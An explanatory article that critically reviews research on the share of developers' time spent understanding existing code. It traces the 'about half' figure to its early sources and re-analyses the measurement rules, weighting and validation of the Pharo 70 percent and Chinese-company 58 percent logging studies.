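# Share of software developers' time spent understanding existing code

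## What counts as understanding code, and where the figure of one half came from

Most programming involves changing software that already exists. A developer who fixes a fault or adds a feature first has to find out how the surrounding code works. Researchers call this program comprehension, or understanding code, and have studied it since the 1970s. Much of their field is based on the belief that understanding code takes a large part of developers' time, perhaps most of it.

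Minelli and colleagues (2015) logged eighteen programmers' activity in their editors and estimated that they spent about 70 percent of their time understanding code. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) put the share at 58 percent for 78 professionals at two companies in China. Long before either study, papers on software maintenance gave the figure as "about half". These figures have a new use now that AI coding agents (systems that carry out a programming task over many steps and hand over a finished change) leave people to review code they have never read. Anyone estimating review time from the older figures needs to know what those figures measured.

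### What the term covers

Researchers studied code comprehension for decades but rarely defined it. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) criticizes experimenters for mostly treating it as whatever their tasks measured. He defines it as "a person's intentional act and degree of accomplishment" in working out what source code means. Researchers could in principle time the act. The degree of accomplishment is how well the developer's mental picture fits the code, given what the developer wants to do with it. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from test answers, brain activity or people's own ratings. Wyrich reports that the common measures mostly don't correlate with one another.

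Studies that give a percentage of time measure only how long developers spend trying to understand code, not whether they succeed. A developer who reads a file for an hour and misunderstands it still adds an hour of comprehension to the total.

Wyrich deliberately limits his definition to source code. The time studies use the wider term "program comprehension" to mean learning how a software system works by reading code and documents, searching, and running the program.

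In this invented example, a developer is fixing an online shop that charges one cent too much on discounted orders. She searches the code for "discount", opens a file and reads a function that passes the price to a rounding routine elsewhere. She reads that routine too but still can't tell whether it rounds each item or the whole order, so she runs the program, pauses it at the line that does the rounding and looks at the values. She changes that line, but a test fails, and she learns from it that the invoices depend on the old rounding. She undoes the change and makes a different one in another file.

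Suppose a developer spends twenty minutes on a job: three searching and clicking, ten reading, five running the program and watching it, and two typing. Comprehension takes 50 percent of the time if only reading counts, 75 percent if watching the program run counts too, and 90 percent if searching is also included, since she searched only in order to understand. She probably learned more from an edit she threw away than from anything she read, though most people would classify it as editing.

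Real sessions show the same mix of activities. In *Quantifying Program Comprehension with Interaction Data* (2014), an earlier paper from the group behind the 70 percent figure, Minelli, Mocci and colleagues logged master's students extending a Java system they had never seen. One student worked for an hour and 48 minutes, moved between files 109 times and made 20 edits. The researchers attributed 65.1 percent of the session to understanding. The student spent the first half reading and navigating, then made all 20 edits in the second half, with more reading and navigating in between.

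So any division of the time needs a rule for what counts as comprehension, and researchers disagree about that rule. They disagree most about navigation, the clicking and searching that brings a developer to the right piece of code. Xia and colleagues say that counting navigation as comprehension is controversial. They report the two separately and invite readers to add them up if they prefer, which seems the right approach.

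Others have cited such figures less carefully. A laboratory study by Ko and colleagues gave a figure of 35 percent, which Minelli and colleagues cite as the time developers spend navigating and Xia and colleagues cite as the time they spend understanding the program. In the trade press, MC Press Online's *How can we significantly improve the maintenance process?* restates a finding that programmers spent a combined 48 percent of their time navigating and reading as half their time "trying to understand code".

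### Four ways to measure the time

Asking developers how they spend their time is the easiest method. A questionnaire can reach hundreds of them, but the answers depend on memory and on what people believe about their own work. A developer who has often heard that half the job is reading code may well answer "half". Asking more often relies less on memory, and *Strategies for Studying Maintenance* lists tools that poll engineers at intervals among the most promising techniques for finding out where the time goes. But every prompt interrupts the work, and engineers still decide how to classify it.

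A researcher who sits beside a developer can find out what each step was for, especially if the developer thinks aloud, but people may work differently when watched. Xia and colleagues raise this concern about a study by Roehm and colleagues, who observed 28 developers for 45 minutes each while the developers commented on what they were doing. The method is also slow. Siegmund (2016), in *Program Comprehension*, points out that researchers have to record, transcribe and analyse all the talk, and that many avoid think-aloud studies for that reason. Those who do run them tend to have few participants and short sessions.

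Screen recordings don't interrupt the developer, and a second person can check the first person's labels. But each label is a judgement about purpose. A still screen full of code looks the same whether the developer is reasoning about the code or thinking about something else. Xia and colleagues object that hand-labelling is subjective, and that nobody could realistically label two weeks of recordings by hand.

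The remaining method uses interaction logs, which are time-stamped records of keystrokes, mouse events and window changes. A logging tool can run for weeks without interrupting developers, and researchers can then classify everyone's events by the same rule. But thinking produces hardly any events. In one session of just under 31 minutes, the 2014 tool recorded 455 events, including 403 quick navigation steps such as opening a browser window or clicking on a method's name. For the rest of the session the developer appeared to be "doing nothing", and Minelli and colleagues counted that time as understanding.

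The researchers removed gaps of more than ten minutes, and developers could pause the recording, but a developer who left for nine minutes without pausing it would still have been counted as understanding code. The log can also undercount understanding, because people think while they scroll and type, and that time is counted as navigation or editing. In sessions like this one, the pauses probably matter more, since the logged events take up so little of the time. Much of a log-based percentage therefore depends on how the researchers treat pauses.

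### A percentage of what

The share also depends on the total time used as the denominator, which gets less attention. Suppose a developer spends two hours of an eight-hour day understanding code, all of it in her editor. She uses the editor for two and a half hours and works on the project at her computer for four. Comprehension then takes up 80 percent of her editor time, 50 percent of her computer time and 25 percent of her day. It might also take up thirty minutes of a forty-minute bug fix that day, or 75 percent. All four figures are correct, and any of them could be reported as the share of time spent understanding code.

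The published studies divide the time spent understanding code by different totals. Laboratory researchers usually divide by the length of a set task. Minelli's group divided by time in the editor, excluding long gaps. Xia and colleagues used "effective working hours", which they define as time at the computer on project-related activities, excluding meals, meetings and other idle periods. None of these totals is the full working day. Perry (1994) considered the possibility that developers spend less than half their time programming. If so, a share of programming time shrinks by more than half when restated as a share of the day.

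The early literature measured comprehension as a share of yet another total, the time spent on maintenance, meaning changes to software already in use. Minelli and colleagues take maintenance to be 55 to 95 percent of a system's total cost and comprehension to be more than half of maintenance, and conclude that comprehension makes up 30 to 50 percent of the whole. This estimate is rough at best because it mixes hours with money, but it shows that comprehension can take half of maintenance time and still take less than half of a developer's time.

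### The sources of the one-half figure

The figure of "about half" usually comes from three works: a 1979 textbook by Zelkowitz, Shaw and Gannon, *Principles of Software Engineering and Design*; an IBM study of program maintenance by Fjeldstad and Hamlen from the same year; and a 1989 article by Corbi in the *IBM Systems Journal*. Xia and colleagues write that all three put comprehension at more than half of maintenance time and rely on anecdotal evidence. Minelli and colleagues had already called the claim an "urban legend" based on decades-old work. This criticism applies to some of the three works more than others.

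Fjeldstad and Hamlen's study is the strongest source for the figure of one half. According to the fullest account of their findings, in Rugaber's *Program Comprehension* (1995), comprehension took 47 percent of the time on enhancement tasks, which add or improve something, and 62 percent on correction tasks, which repair faults. They presented their report, *Application Program Maintenance Study: Report to Our Respondents*, to GUIDE, an association of IBM's customers. The word "Respondents" implies a survey. If there was one, "anecdotal" is too harsh a description, because someone collected answers and separated the two types of work.

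It is still weak support for a general rule. Neither Rugaber nor the later papers that cite the study for "half" report how many people responded, or whether they took their hours from timesheets or from memory. The category was also broad. It covered reading the documentation, scanning the source code and understanding the changes to be made. The last of these partly involves understanding a request, which a developer would have to do even if she knew the code by heart.

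The two percentages combine to "more than half" only if corrections take up more than a fifth of the total time on the two kinds of task. If they take up less, the combined share is a little under half. Citing authors dropped the distinction between the two kinds of task. Minelli and colleagues, for example, summarize Fjeldstad and Hamlen as claiming that comprehension occupies half of developers' time, without mentioning maintenance tasks.

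Both Minelli's group and Xia's cite the textbook by Zelkowitz and his co-authors for the claim that comprehension takes more than half of maintenance time. *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out*, a page from the online book of the Glamorous Toolkit programming environment, traces the subject to the same textbook but reports a different figure from it, that 67 percent of development goes to maintenance. According to that page, the textbook doesn't explain where the figure came from. The textbook may also contain a separate remark about comprehension, but the simpler explanation is that someone along the chain of citations mistook a figure for maintenance for one about comprehension. If so, the textbook provides no evidence of how much time comprehension takes.

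Sources that cite Corbi report his claim differently. *Program Understanding*, a page on the Program-Transformation.Org wiki, cites him as reporting that up to 50 percent of maintenance effort goes into trying to understand code. Hillegersberg (1995) cites him as saying that programmers spend most of their time studying old code before they can implement an enhancement. Xia and colleagues give his figure as more than half of maintenance time. These versions cannot all be right, because "up to 50 percent" excludes "more than half".

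None of these accounts credits Corbi with a sample or measurement of his own. His title, *Program Understanding: Challenge for the 1990s*, suggests an argument for more research, and he was most likely repeating other people's figures. His article should not count as independent confirmation of the 1979 study unless it turns out to contain data.

That leaves a single source, probably a survey of unknown size, for a number that became common knowledge. *Strategies for Studying Maintenance* calls it "well known" that understanding code consumes a high percentage of an engineer's time, but says in the next sentence that too little is known about what takes up maintainers' time. Perry warned in 1994 that the few existing studies of programmers had given rise to many myths.

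The weak starting point matters most for claims about change over time. Siegmund writes that the time developers need to understand code has stayed constant for thirty years, and Glamorous Toolkit makes much the same claim about four decades. Such claims need comparable early and late measurements. The early one would have to be Fjeldstad and Hamlen's, which apparently came from asking people about maintenance tasks. The late ones come from software that logged clicks and keystrokes during whatever work developers were doing. Because the methods differ so much, similar percentages could be a coincidence.

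## Eighteen Pharo programmers recorded in their editor: 70 percent

Minelli, Mocci and Lanza (2015) report the 70 percent figure in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*. They tested the old figure of one half using their own logging tool, DFlow, which runs inside Pharo, an open-source development environment for the programming language Smalltalk. Unlike most editors, Pharo shows code in overlapping windows instead of tabs, and a developer normally sees one method (a single named routine) at a time instead of a whole file.

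The researchers asked for volunteers on the Pharo developers' mailing list. Eighteen people took part: seven professionals, nine doctoral students and two master's students. Eleven had used Pharo for more than five years and only one was a novice. They worked on their own projects rather than assigned tasks, so presumably on code they largely knew already. They started and stopped the recorder themselves.

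DFlow split a recording wherever more than five minutes passed without an event in Pharo, and discarded the gap. That left 738 sessions averaging sixteen minutes, with a total of 197 hours and about 5 million events. Nearly nine in ten events were mouse movements, clicks or scrolls.

### From events to "understanding"

Events have time stamps but no durations, so to measure time the researchers first joined events into sprees. A spree is a run of mouse or keyboard events in one window, each less than a second after the one before. A spree also ends when the window changes or the programmer takes a meaningful action, such as saving a method or opening another one. The researchers then grouped neighbouring sprees into activities: searches, inspections (looking at the contents of an object while the program runs) and everything else. The 5 million events formed 174,366 sprees, which formed 31,609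 activities.

The time in a spree is categorized by what the programmer does. Typing in a code window counts as editing, and searching or clicking through to another method counts as navigation. Moving and resizing windows is a separate category. If the mouse leaves the Pharo window, the time until the next activity counts as time outside the editor.

Three things count as understanding: inspection, "mouse drifting" (mouse movement without a click), and every gap of more than one second between sprees, up to the five-minute idle limit. Gaps count whether they fall within an activity or between two activities.

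Here is how the rules would sort one invented minute of work.

| Seconds | What the developer does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Follows the code with the mouse as she reads | Understanding (mouse drifting) |
| 4–12 | Reads on without touching anything | Understanding (pause) |
| 12–14 | Clicks the name of another method | Navigation |
| 14–32 | Reads it for six seconds, then looks at her phone for twelve | Understanding (pause) |
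| 32–36 | Types | Editing |
| 36–39 | Stops to think of a name for a new variable | Understanding (pause) |
| 39–42 | Types and saves | Editing |
| 42–47 | Looks over the result | Understanding (pause) |
| 47–50 | Drags a window aside | Window handling |
| 50–60 | Reads documentation in a web browser | Outside the editor |

Understanding takes up 38 of the 60 seconds, or 63 percent. This figure includes the 12 seconds on the phone and the 3 seconds spent inventing a name, but excludes the 10 seconds spent reading documentation.

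### What makes up the 70 percent

The rules classified an average of 69.85 percent of the time in the real recordings as understanding. Window handling accounted for 13.81 percent, time outside the editor for 7.88 percent, editing for 4.90 percent and navigation for 3.56 percent.

Pauses account for 65.5 of the 69.85 percentage points, or about 94 percent of the understanding time. Mouse drifting adds 3.46 points and inspection 0.87. So DFlow mostly detected that nobody was touching the mouse or keyboard for about two-thirds of the recorded time. This is solid evidence of how little of a programmer's time goes into typing, but it is an assumption that the programmers were understanding code during the pauses.

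The researchers watched screen recordings of several sessions and found that during much of the mouse drifting, programmers were reading and using the mouse as a pointer. They report no such check on the pauses, which contribute nineteen times as much to the total.

### Whose hours they were

The sample is very uneven. Three doctoral students supplied about 86 percent of the hours, and one of them supplied 407 of the 738 sessions. The seven professionals recorded about 19 hours in total, and one of them recorded less than five minutes.

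This is one of Xia and colleagues' main objections to the study. They also say it covered "over 700 working hours", more than three times the real total. They probably mistook the roughly 740 sessions for hours.

The published average weights each developer by number of sessions, so the student with 407 sessions gets more than half the weight. The paper gives hours and percentages for each developer, so readers can recalculate the average with different weights.

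| Developers and weighting | Understanding |
|---|---|
| All eighteen, by sessions (as published) | 69.85% |
| All eighteen, by hours | 68.5% |
| All eighteen, equal weights | 68.8% |
| Seven professionals, by hours | 70.9% |
| All but the student with the most hours, by hours | 63.4% |
| All but the student with the second-most hours, by hours | 74.1% |

The professionals spent almost the same share of their time understanding code as the whole group did. This considerably weakens the objection about students, although 19 hours is a small sample.

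The last two rows are more worrying. By these rules, the student with the most hours spent 75 percent of them on understanding, and the student with the second-most spent 53 percent. The second figure is low largely because that student spent 29 percent of the time handling windows, which may have as much to do with Pharo as with programming. Leaving out one person can move the result by five points in either direction, so the decimals in 69.85 mean very little. The data support an estimate of about 70 percent for these people under these rules, but not much more precision than that.

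### Whether the pauses were understanding

Changing the weights does not remove the assumption about pauses, because every developer's percentage depends on it. Minelli and colleagues acknowledge that a pause might be a small interruption, such as a programmer checking a phone, and that the opposite error could occur if a developer outside Pharo is reading documentation. They believe the two errors offset each other, but they had not tested this and left it for future work.

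The errors nearly cancel in the invented minute, which has twelve seconds on the phone and ten seconds of documentation. Over the whole dataset, they can cancel only to a limited extent, because time outside the editor was only 7.88 percent of the total. Even if the developers spent all of it reading about their code, it would offset distraction during at most 12 percent of the pause time.

The data leave out longer spells of reading outside the editor. If a developer had read documentation in a browser for six minutes, the session would have ended and that time would not have been counted. Xia and colleagues later addressed this by also logging other applications.

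Counting planning as understanding may be a bigger problem than distraction. The researchers describe a pause as time for reflecting on what one has just written and planning the next steps, and they count all of this as program understanding. But planning new code is different from working out what existing code does. More than half of the pause time, 37.8 of the 65.5 points, fell within activities, for example between two bursts of typing in the same window. The researchers take this to mean that developers work on understanding code throughout their other activities. Some of that time must also have been spent deciding what to type next.

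If programmers spent 30 percent of the pause time on something other than understanding code, such as planning or daydreaming, the comprehension share would fall from 70 percent to 50 percent. If they spent half of it that way, the share would fall to 37 percent.

In the published totals, the pauses add up to about 126 hours. There can't have been more pauses than sprees, so the average pause lasted at least 2.6 seconds. If the true average was close to that, most pauses were too short for looking at a phone, and distraction was probably a minor problem. But a few long gaps could still account for much of the time, since just over one four-minute gap per session would make up half of the 126 hours. The paper doesn't break down the pauses by length, so we can't tell how much of the time came from long gaps.

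One session shows how hard this is to judge from a log. A master's student recorded a single session of nearly two hours, and the rules classed 94 percent of it as understanding, almost all of it pauses between activities. The researchers suggest that the task may have needed an unusual amount of understanding, but the student could equally have been talking to a colleague and nudging the mouse every few minutes. By contrast, one doctoral student spent 41 percent of the time on understanding and a lot of time handling windows and working outside Pharo, from which the researchers infer that this person was not concentrating.

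The researchers took the one-second threshold from the "psychological refractory period", which they use as the delay between the end of a physical action and the start of reflection. They tried values between 0.15 and 1.5 seconds and report that their findings didn't change, though they don't give the alternative results. Bouraffa, Fuhrmann and Maalej (2023), in *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension*, describe the same period as a delay in people's responses when two stimuli follow each other closely. On either description, the threshold could at best mark when thinking may begin, not whether the thinking concerns existing code, new code or something unrelated.

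The paper's conclusion that "motionless staring at the screen is thus legitimized" is circular, because its rules classified motionless staring as understanding from the start.

The researchers also draw a conclusion about interruptions that the data don't support. Developers spent more time on understanding in sessions where they left the Pharo window more often (a correlation of 0.63). The researchers take this as consistent with interruptions slowing comprehension, and advise against interrupting programmers. But they compared total exits with total understanding time, and longer sessions tend to have more of both. Comparing the share of understanding time, or sessions of equal length, would have been a better test. They also treat time outside Pharo as distraction here, although they allow elsewhere that some of it might be useful reading.

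### Earlier and later uses of the method

The 2014 pilot had already produced an estimate of around 70 percent with a cruder method. Minelli and colleagues had recordings from fifteen people, seven Pharo developers and the Java students, but no keystrokes or mouse movements. The Pharo log recorded an edit only once the developer had finished it, so the researchers guessed the editing time as a fraction of the time since the previous activity. They made a similar guess for inspections, assigned half a second to each navigation event, and counted the remaining time as understanding.

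The researchers calculated results for a range of guesses. With both fractions at 10 percent, understanding took 88 percent of the time in the Pharo sessions. With both at 90 percent, it took 54 percent. For the Java data, where only editing needed a guess, the range was 56 to 94 percent. For one Java student, it was 24 to 91 percent. Setting the fractions at one half gives 70.7 percent for Pharo and 75.1 percent for Java.

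Recording keystrokes in the 2015 study was an improvement because it removed the guess about editing. But the study also counted every pause of more than a second between keystrokes as understanding. The similarity between 70.7 and 69.85 percent is only weak confirmation, since the earlier figure came from the middle setting of two guesses.

The pilot's rule for leftover time also weakens the comparison between languages. In 2015 the researchers answered the objection that Pharo is an unusual environment by citing the pilot, which had found no significant difference between Java and Smalltalk. But under that rule, any two groups who spend most of their time not clicking will get similar results, whatever they are doing.

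In *Taming the IDE with Fine-grained Interaction Data* (2016), a study mainly of how cluttered developers' screens get, Minelli, Mocci and colleagues applied their 2015 rules to a larger set of Pharo recordings. They classed 595 of the 771 hours recorded from seventeen open-source and academic developers as understanding. They describe this as around 80 percent of a session, though dividing the two totals gives 77 percent. Most of the sessions again came from a few people, in this case five. The method has therefore given a high figure for Pharo developers more than once, but this study used the same tool and one-second rule, so it can't show that the pauses were comprehension.

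The study by Bouraffa and colleagues gives a better idea of what happens when the rules change. They tested whether laying code files out on a large canvas helps people understand a program better than showing the files in tabs. They gave twenty participants, thirteen of them working developers, three tasks in an unfamiliar app of about 15,000 lines. The participants had to find the code behind certain features and mark the lines that caused faults, but they could not edit anything.

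The researchers adapted the 2015 method, but their tool logged only larger actions, such as opening a file, looking up a definition or marking a line. They used an idle limit of ten minutes instead of five. By their description, they counted a gap between two navigation events as navigation, and counted a gap as understanding only if it fell between different kinds of activity. The Pharo study had also counted pauses within an activity as understanding, and these made up more than half of its pause time.

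The minutes that Bouraffa and colleagues report for each participant add up to 54 percent of the total for understanding and 30 percent for navigation. The share for understanding ranged from 36 to 71 percent between individuals. But the participants' only task was to work out how an unfamiliar program behaved, so nearly all of their time went on comprehension in the ordinary sense of the word. Bouraffa and colleagues warn that their coarser log may have led them to underestimate understanding time.

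## Seventy-eight developers at two Chinese companies: 58 percent

The Pharo recordings came mostly from three doctoral students and covered only what they did in their editor. Xia and colleagues used the same method to record 78 professionals for 3,148 hours in the programs they normally worked in, and classed 57.62 percent of that time as comprehension.

The developers worked for Insigma Global Service and Hengtian, two outsourcing companies that write software for banks and other clients. The companies had about 1,250 developers, but the researchers couldn't record anyone who worked at a client's office or under strict security rules, and their tool ran only on Windows. They also left out eight projects in languages other than Java and C#, eight that were nearly finished and two that had just started. That left seven projects with 410 developers, of whom 83 agreed to two weeks of logging.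 The researchers then dropped four people who had recorded less than five hours and one who had recorded 96 hours. They interviewed ten participants as well.

These were paid developers working on commercial systems of 0.3 to 11 million lines of code. The median participant recorded 37.4 hours, so no small group could dominate the data, as one did in the Pharo study. But four out of five people invited did not take part, and their habits may differ from those of the volunteers.

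### What the tool counted as comprehension

The logging tool, ActivitySpace, recorded mouse and keyboard events through the operating system. It covered code editors (mainly Eclipse and Visual Studio), web browsers, and document programs such as Word, Excel and PDF readers. Other programs typically took up less than 2 percent of the time, and the researchers ignored them.

Di Rosa, Mocci and D'Ambros, one of whom had worked on the Pharo study, point out that a log that covers only the editor can misclassify development time, because a developer who leaves the editor to read documentation may still be working on the same task.

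ActivitySpace grouped events into sprees with the same one-second threshold as the Pharo study, then classified each spree by the window where it took place. Activity in a console, an error list or a breakpoint window counted as comprehension. Activity in a file tree, a search window, a browser's address bar or a search engine's pages counted as navigation.

If the window didn't determine the category, the tool used the events. A spree of only mouse movement or scrolling counted as comprehension, and a spree made up mostly of typing counted as editing. The rest counted as navigation or comprehension, depending on which kind of click or shortcut was more common. The rules make no exception for typing outside the code editor, so "editing" probably includes emails and reports as well as code.

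Pauses of one second to five minutes again counted as comprehension, whether the developer was in a code editor, a browser or a Word document. The two studies treated longer pauses differently.

| Gap without any mouse or keyboard event | Pharo study | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| One second to five minutes | Understanding | Comprehension |
| Five minutes to one hour | Left out of the total | In the total, but not comprehension |
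| More than one hour | Left out of the total | Left out of the total |

Xia and colleagues treat a gap of five minutes to an hour as a short break or a chat with coworkers, and count it in the total because the developer is still in "a working mode". They don't name a category for this time, but by elimination it must be "other". Their definition of effective working hours excludes meals and meetings, but under these rules a forty-minute lunch or meeting is counted.

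This can change the percentage a lot. Suppose a developer works at her computer for 140 minutes, of which 105 count as comprehension, and goes to a 40-minute meeting halfway through. Her comprehension share is 75 percent under the Pharo rule for gaps, but 58 percent under the rule used in China.

In the real data, "other" took up 13.40 percent of the time. It probably also included visits to news, shopping and similar websites, which the researchers filtered out of the work categories. Excluding all "other" time from the total would raise the comprehension share from 57.62 to 66.5 percent. So up to nine of the twelve points between the Pharo result and this one could come from how "other" time was treated rather than from differences between the two groups of developers.

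### Where the 58 percent went

The developers spent 23.96 percent of their time on navigation and 5.02 percent on editing. Editing took almost the same share in the Pharo study (4.90 percent), but the navigation share is nearly seven times as high here, partly because it includes web searches. Counting navigation as comprehension gives 82 percent for the Chinese developers and 73 percent for the Pharo developers, which reverses the order of the two studies.

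The researchers also divided the comprehension time by application.

| Application | Share of recorded time | Share of comprehension time |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 27.26% | 47% |
| Code editors | 19.95% | 35% |
| Document editors | 10.38% | 18% |

Comprehension inside the code editor took only a fifth of the recorded time. People who cite the study rarely mention this figure, though it matters to anyone who takes "58 percent" to mean reading existing code.

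The researchers randomly sampled 3,000 of the 20,678 web pages in the data and sorted them by purpose. They found that 42.8 percent were for searching for solutions, a category that included search engines, question-and-answer sites and documentation for code libraries. Another 24.3 percent were for testing and debugging, 14.2 percent for project or company management, such as filing a monthly report, and 8.5 percent for learning. Email and online forums made up 6.5 percent, and entertainment and other unrelated pages made up the rest.

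These are percentages of pages, not of time. If the time followed the same pattern, management and communication would account for between five and six of the 58 percentage points. Some of that reading concerned the code, such as bug reports received by email, but some of it, such as monthly reports, had little to do with how a program works.

Searching for solutions is harder to classify. One interviewee said he pastes code he doesn't understand into a search engine, which is clearly an attempt to understand existing code. Another developer, who had little experience with database connections, needed to understand a connection error and searched three times before finding a relevant answer. His first search was for how to connect to a database in Java, which is general knowledge, not specific to his program. Both cases count as comprehension under the researchers' definition, which covers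 tutorials and documents, but a developer who knew databases well might not have needed the database searches, even in unfamiliar code.

In document editors, the developers spent most of their time on requirements and design documents. Developers have to read these to know what a program should do, even if they know the code well.

The 20 percent for code editors is also only a rough measure of reading code. It includes pauses in which developers were planning what to type next, but excludes the searching and clicking they did to find the right code. It also includes time spent testing web pages that ran on the developer's own machine, because the researchers counted these pages as part of the editor. Still, it is much closer than 58 percent to what most people mean by understanding existing code.

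### Experience

Time spent on comprehension varied most with professional experience. Developers with less than three years spent 66.37 percent of their time on it, those with three to five years spent 55.97 percent, and those with more than five years spent 44.43 percent.

The published variances imply that experience accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between developers. Within each experience group, individuals typically differed from the group's average by only about six percentage points, which is surprisingly uniform for people on seven different projects. By contrast, twenty people doing the same three tasks in the experiment by Bouraffa and colleagues ranged from 36 to 71 percent. Another study should confirm the gradient with experience before anyone relies on its exact size.

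Part of the gradient could come from the rule for long gaps. Senior developers probably go to more meetings, and a meeting of less than an hour adds to their total time but not to their comprehension time. Suppose "other" took up 30 percent of the senior developers' time and 10 percent of the juniors'. Excluding it, comprehension would take up 63 percent of the seniors' time and 74 percent of the juniors', and the gap would shrink from 22 points to about 10. Xia and colleagues don't report navigation, editing and other time by experience, so readers can't check this.

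Meetings probably don't explain the whole difference, though, because they would lower the comprehension share in every application, and the difference was mainly in the code editor. The experience groups did not differ significantly in browsers or document editors.

If experience does reduce the time developers spend on comprehension, they may be getting better at reading code in general, or they may have seen similar code before. The interviews suggest that familiarity with similar code matters a lot. The companies tended to keep people on projects in the same field, and one developer with more than seven years' experience said he could often tell from a requirements document how the code would look, because most of his projects were similar. He said he would still spend a lot of time on comprehension if a project was unlike any he had done before. The study recorded years in the profession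 but not how long each person had worked on the project, so it can't separate skill from familiarity.

The same developer disagreed with the finding when the researchers sent him their results. In his experience, senior people need more time for comprehension because they review code and design systems. One other interviewee disagreed, and the remaining eight agreed.

### Language, libraries and project phase

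Xia and colleagues also report that developers on Java projects spent more of their time on comprehension than those on C# projects, and that developers on released software ("maintenance") spent more than those on unreleased software ("development"). The published averages are the same for both comparisons, 63.22 and 53.54 percent. This must be a mistake, because the two comparisons group the projects differently. Judging by the published variances, the gap was about 8.7 points for language and 9.7 for phase, so the language averages are probably the wrong ones.

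| Project | Language | Phase | Lines of code | Outside libraries | Participants | Comprehension | In code editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Java | Maintenance | 3 million | 25 | 10 | 64.05% | 32.22% |
| A | Java | Maintenance | 10 million | 22 | 18 | 63.37% | 36.76% |
| C | Java | Development | 1 million | 18 | 5 | 58.86% | 14.04% |
| E | C# | Development | 5 million | 6 | 17 | 56.15% | 16.08% |
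| B | C# | Maintenance | 2 million | 4 | 4 | 55.80% | 14.03% |
| D | Java | Development | 0.3 million | 14 | 4 | 53.32% | 18.39% |
| G | C# | Development | 11 million | 2 | 21 | 51.80% | 8.58% |

Language and phase overlap so much that the data can hardly separate them. Most of the Java developers worked on released software, and nearly all of the C# developers worked on unreleased software. Only 13 people, on projects B, C and D, had a different combination. Weighting the projects by their participants gives these averages:

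| | Java | C# |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 63.6% (28 people) | 55.8% (4 people) |
| Development | 56.4% (9 people) | 53.7% (38 people) |

Among the unreleased projects, the share of time spent on comprehension is less than three points higher for Java than for C#. Among the C# projects, it is about two points higher in maintenance than in development. Most of the difference between languages and between phases comes from projects A and F, which combine Java with maintenance and also stand out for how much comprehension took place in the editor. Anything else those two projects had in common could explain the result equally well. The significance tests treat each developer as independent evidence, but comparisons of languages and phases rest on only seven projects.

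The rules may also have counted more of Java developers' time as comprehension. In Eclipse, activity in the window for Git, which tracks changes to code, counted as comprehension. Similar work in Visual Studio's Team Explorer window counted as navigation. The study doesn't show how much time this affected.

Interviewees had other explanations. One said that Java projects use more outside libraries (ready-made code written by others), which developers have to understand. The researchers counted the libraries in each project and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between that count and the share of time spent on comprehension. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the projects by either measure gave the same order.

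Every Java project used at least 14 libraries and no C# project used more than six, so comparing the two languages can't separate the effect of libraries from that of language. Within each language, though, the projects come in the same order by number of libraries as by share of time spent on comprehension. With four Java projects and three C# projects, random orders would have a 1 in 144 chance of matching this way. This makes libraries a more convincing explanation than language, though seven projects are too few to rule out other causes. Developers who use many libraries write less code themselves, so a higher share of comprehension doesn't necessarily mean more hours of it.

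One interviewee attributed the difference between phases to staff turnover. He said that sometimes half his team would leave a maintenance project, and the newcomers then needed time to understand the code. Another said that before a release, developers spend more time on requirements and less on source code. The split by application supports his explanation, since comprehension in document editors took 13.72 percent of the time on unreleased projects and 5.71 percent on released ones.

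The researchers also argue that unreleased projects have much less code to search through, but their figures contradict this. The largest of the seven projects, G, was unreleased and had the lowest comprehension share, while the youngest, F, had the highest.

### Whether the validation tested the pauses

Xia and colleagues checked their tool against developers' own accounts. They recorded the screens of two developers for four hours each, then reviewed the videos with them to label what they had been doing. The tool put comprehension at 58.26 percent of one developer's time, and the manual labels put it at 58.31 percent. For the other developer, the figures were 62.38 and 62.30 percent. The two methods differed by no more than 0.23 percentage points in any category. The Pharo researchers had no such check on whether programmers were thinking about code when they paused.

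This may not have tested the pauses. In the published account, the developers labelled sprees, and the pauses fall between sprees. In an earlier draft by Xia and colleagues, the developers labelled every second of the video, which would have included the pauses. Both versions report identical results, so at least one description must be inaccurate.

The agreement is also suspiciously close, since 0.05 points of four hours is about seven seconds. If the developers had judged the pauses independently, they would surely have disagreed with the tool more often. For example, the tool counts a three-second pause in the middle of a line of code as comprehension, but most people would call it writing. According to the published account, the researchers "confirm the categories" with the developers, who probably saw the tool's labels and corrected the few that looked wrong.

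Even a careful version of this test would depend on memory, and few people could say afterwards what they were thinking during each pause. The two developers were also unusual in spending 14 to 15 percent of their time editing, about three times the average in the main study.

The researchers also tried different thresholds for the shortest pause.

| Shortest pause counted | Comprehension | Navigation |
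|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 61.05% | 17.01% |
| 0.8 seconds | 59.15% | 21.38% |
| 1.0 second | 58.87% | 24.83% |
| 1.2 seconds | 56.78% | 25.85% |
| 1.5 seconds | 53.03% | 31.28% |

Xia and colleagues helpfully give the figures for different thresholds, whereas the Pharo researchers had said only that their findings didn't change. Changing the threshold moves the result by eight points, about as much as the difference between Java and C#, though Xia and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter because comprehension always takes more than half the time. The row for one second should match the main result of 57.62 percent but does not. Its navigation and editing figures are the same as project B's, so someone may have copied them from the wrong place.

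The researchers did not vary the five-minute limit, which could matter more because a few long gaps could make up much of the time, as in the Pharo study. They also did not report how much of the 57.62 percent consists of pauses, which made up about 94 percent of the understanding time in the Pharo study. The share may be lower here, because scrolling through web pages and documents also counts as comprehension, but the published results don't show how much lower.

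### Causes of long sessions

To find out why comprehension took so long, the researchers picked 200 random sessions in which a developer had spent more than twenty minutes on it. Two of the researchers replayed each session from the logged events and screenshots and assigned it one or more causes.

| Cause | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Missing or insufficient comments in the code | 92 |
| Repeated web searches and browsing of results | 83 |
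| Missing, ambiguous or incomplete documents | 79 |
| Meaningless names in the code | 75 |
| Very long classes or methods | 63 |
| Inconsistent coding style | 42 |
| Code spread over a hierarchy of related classes | 38 |
| Searching for the right document | 12 |

One method opened five files and named them "br1" to "br5", and developers kept going back to check which was which. One developer spent thirty minutes looking for a fault in a class of more than 2,000 lines. Another lost more than two hours because the description of the rules for transferring funds was vague. In 30 of the sessions, developers added their own comments after working out what the code did.

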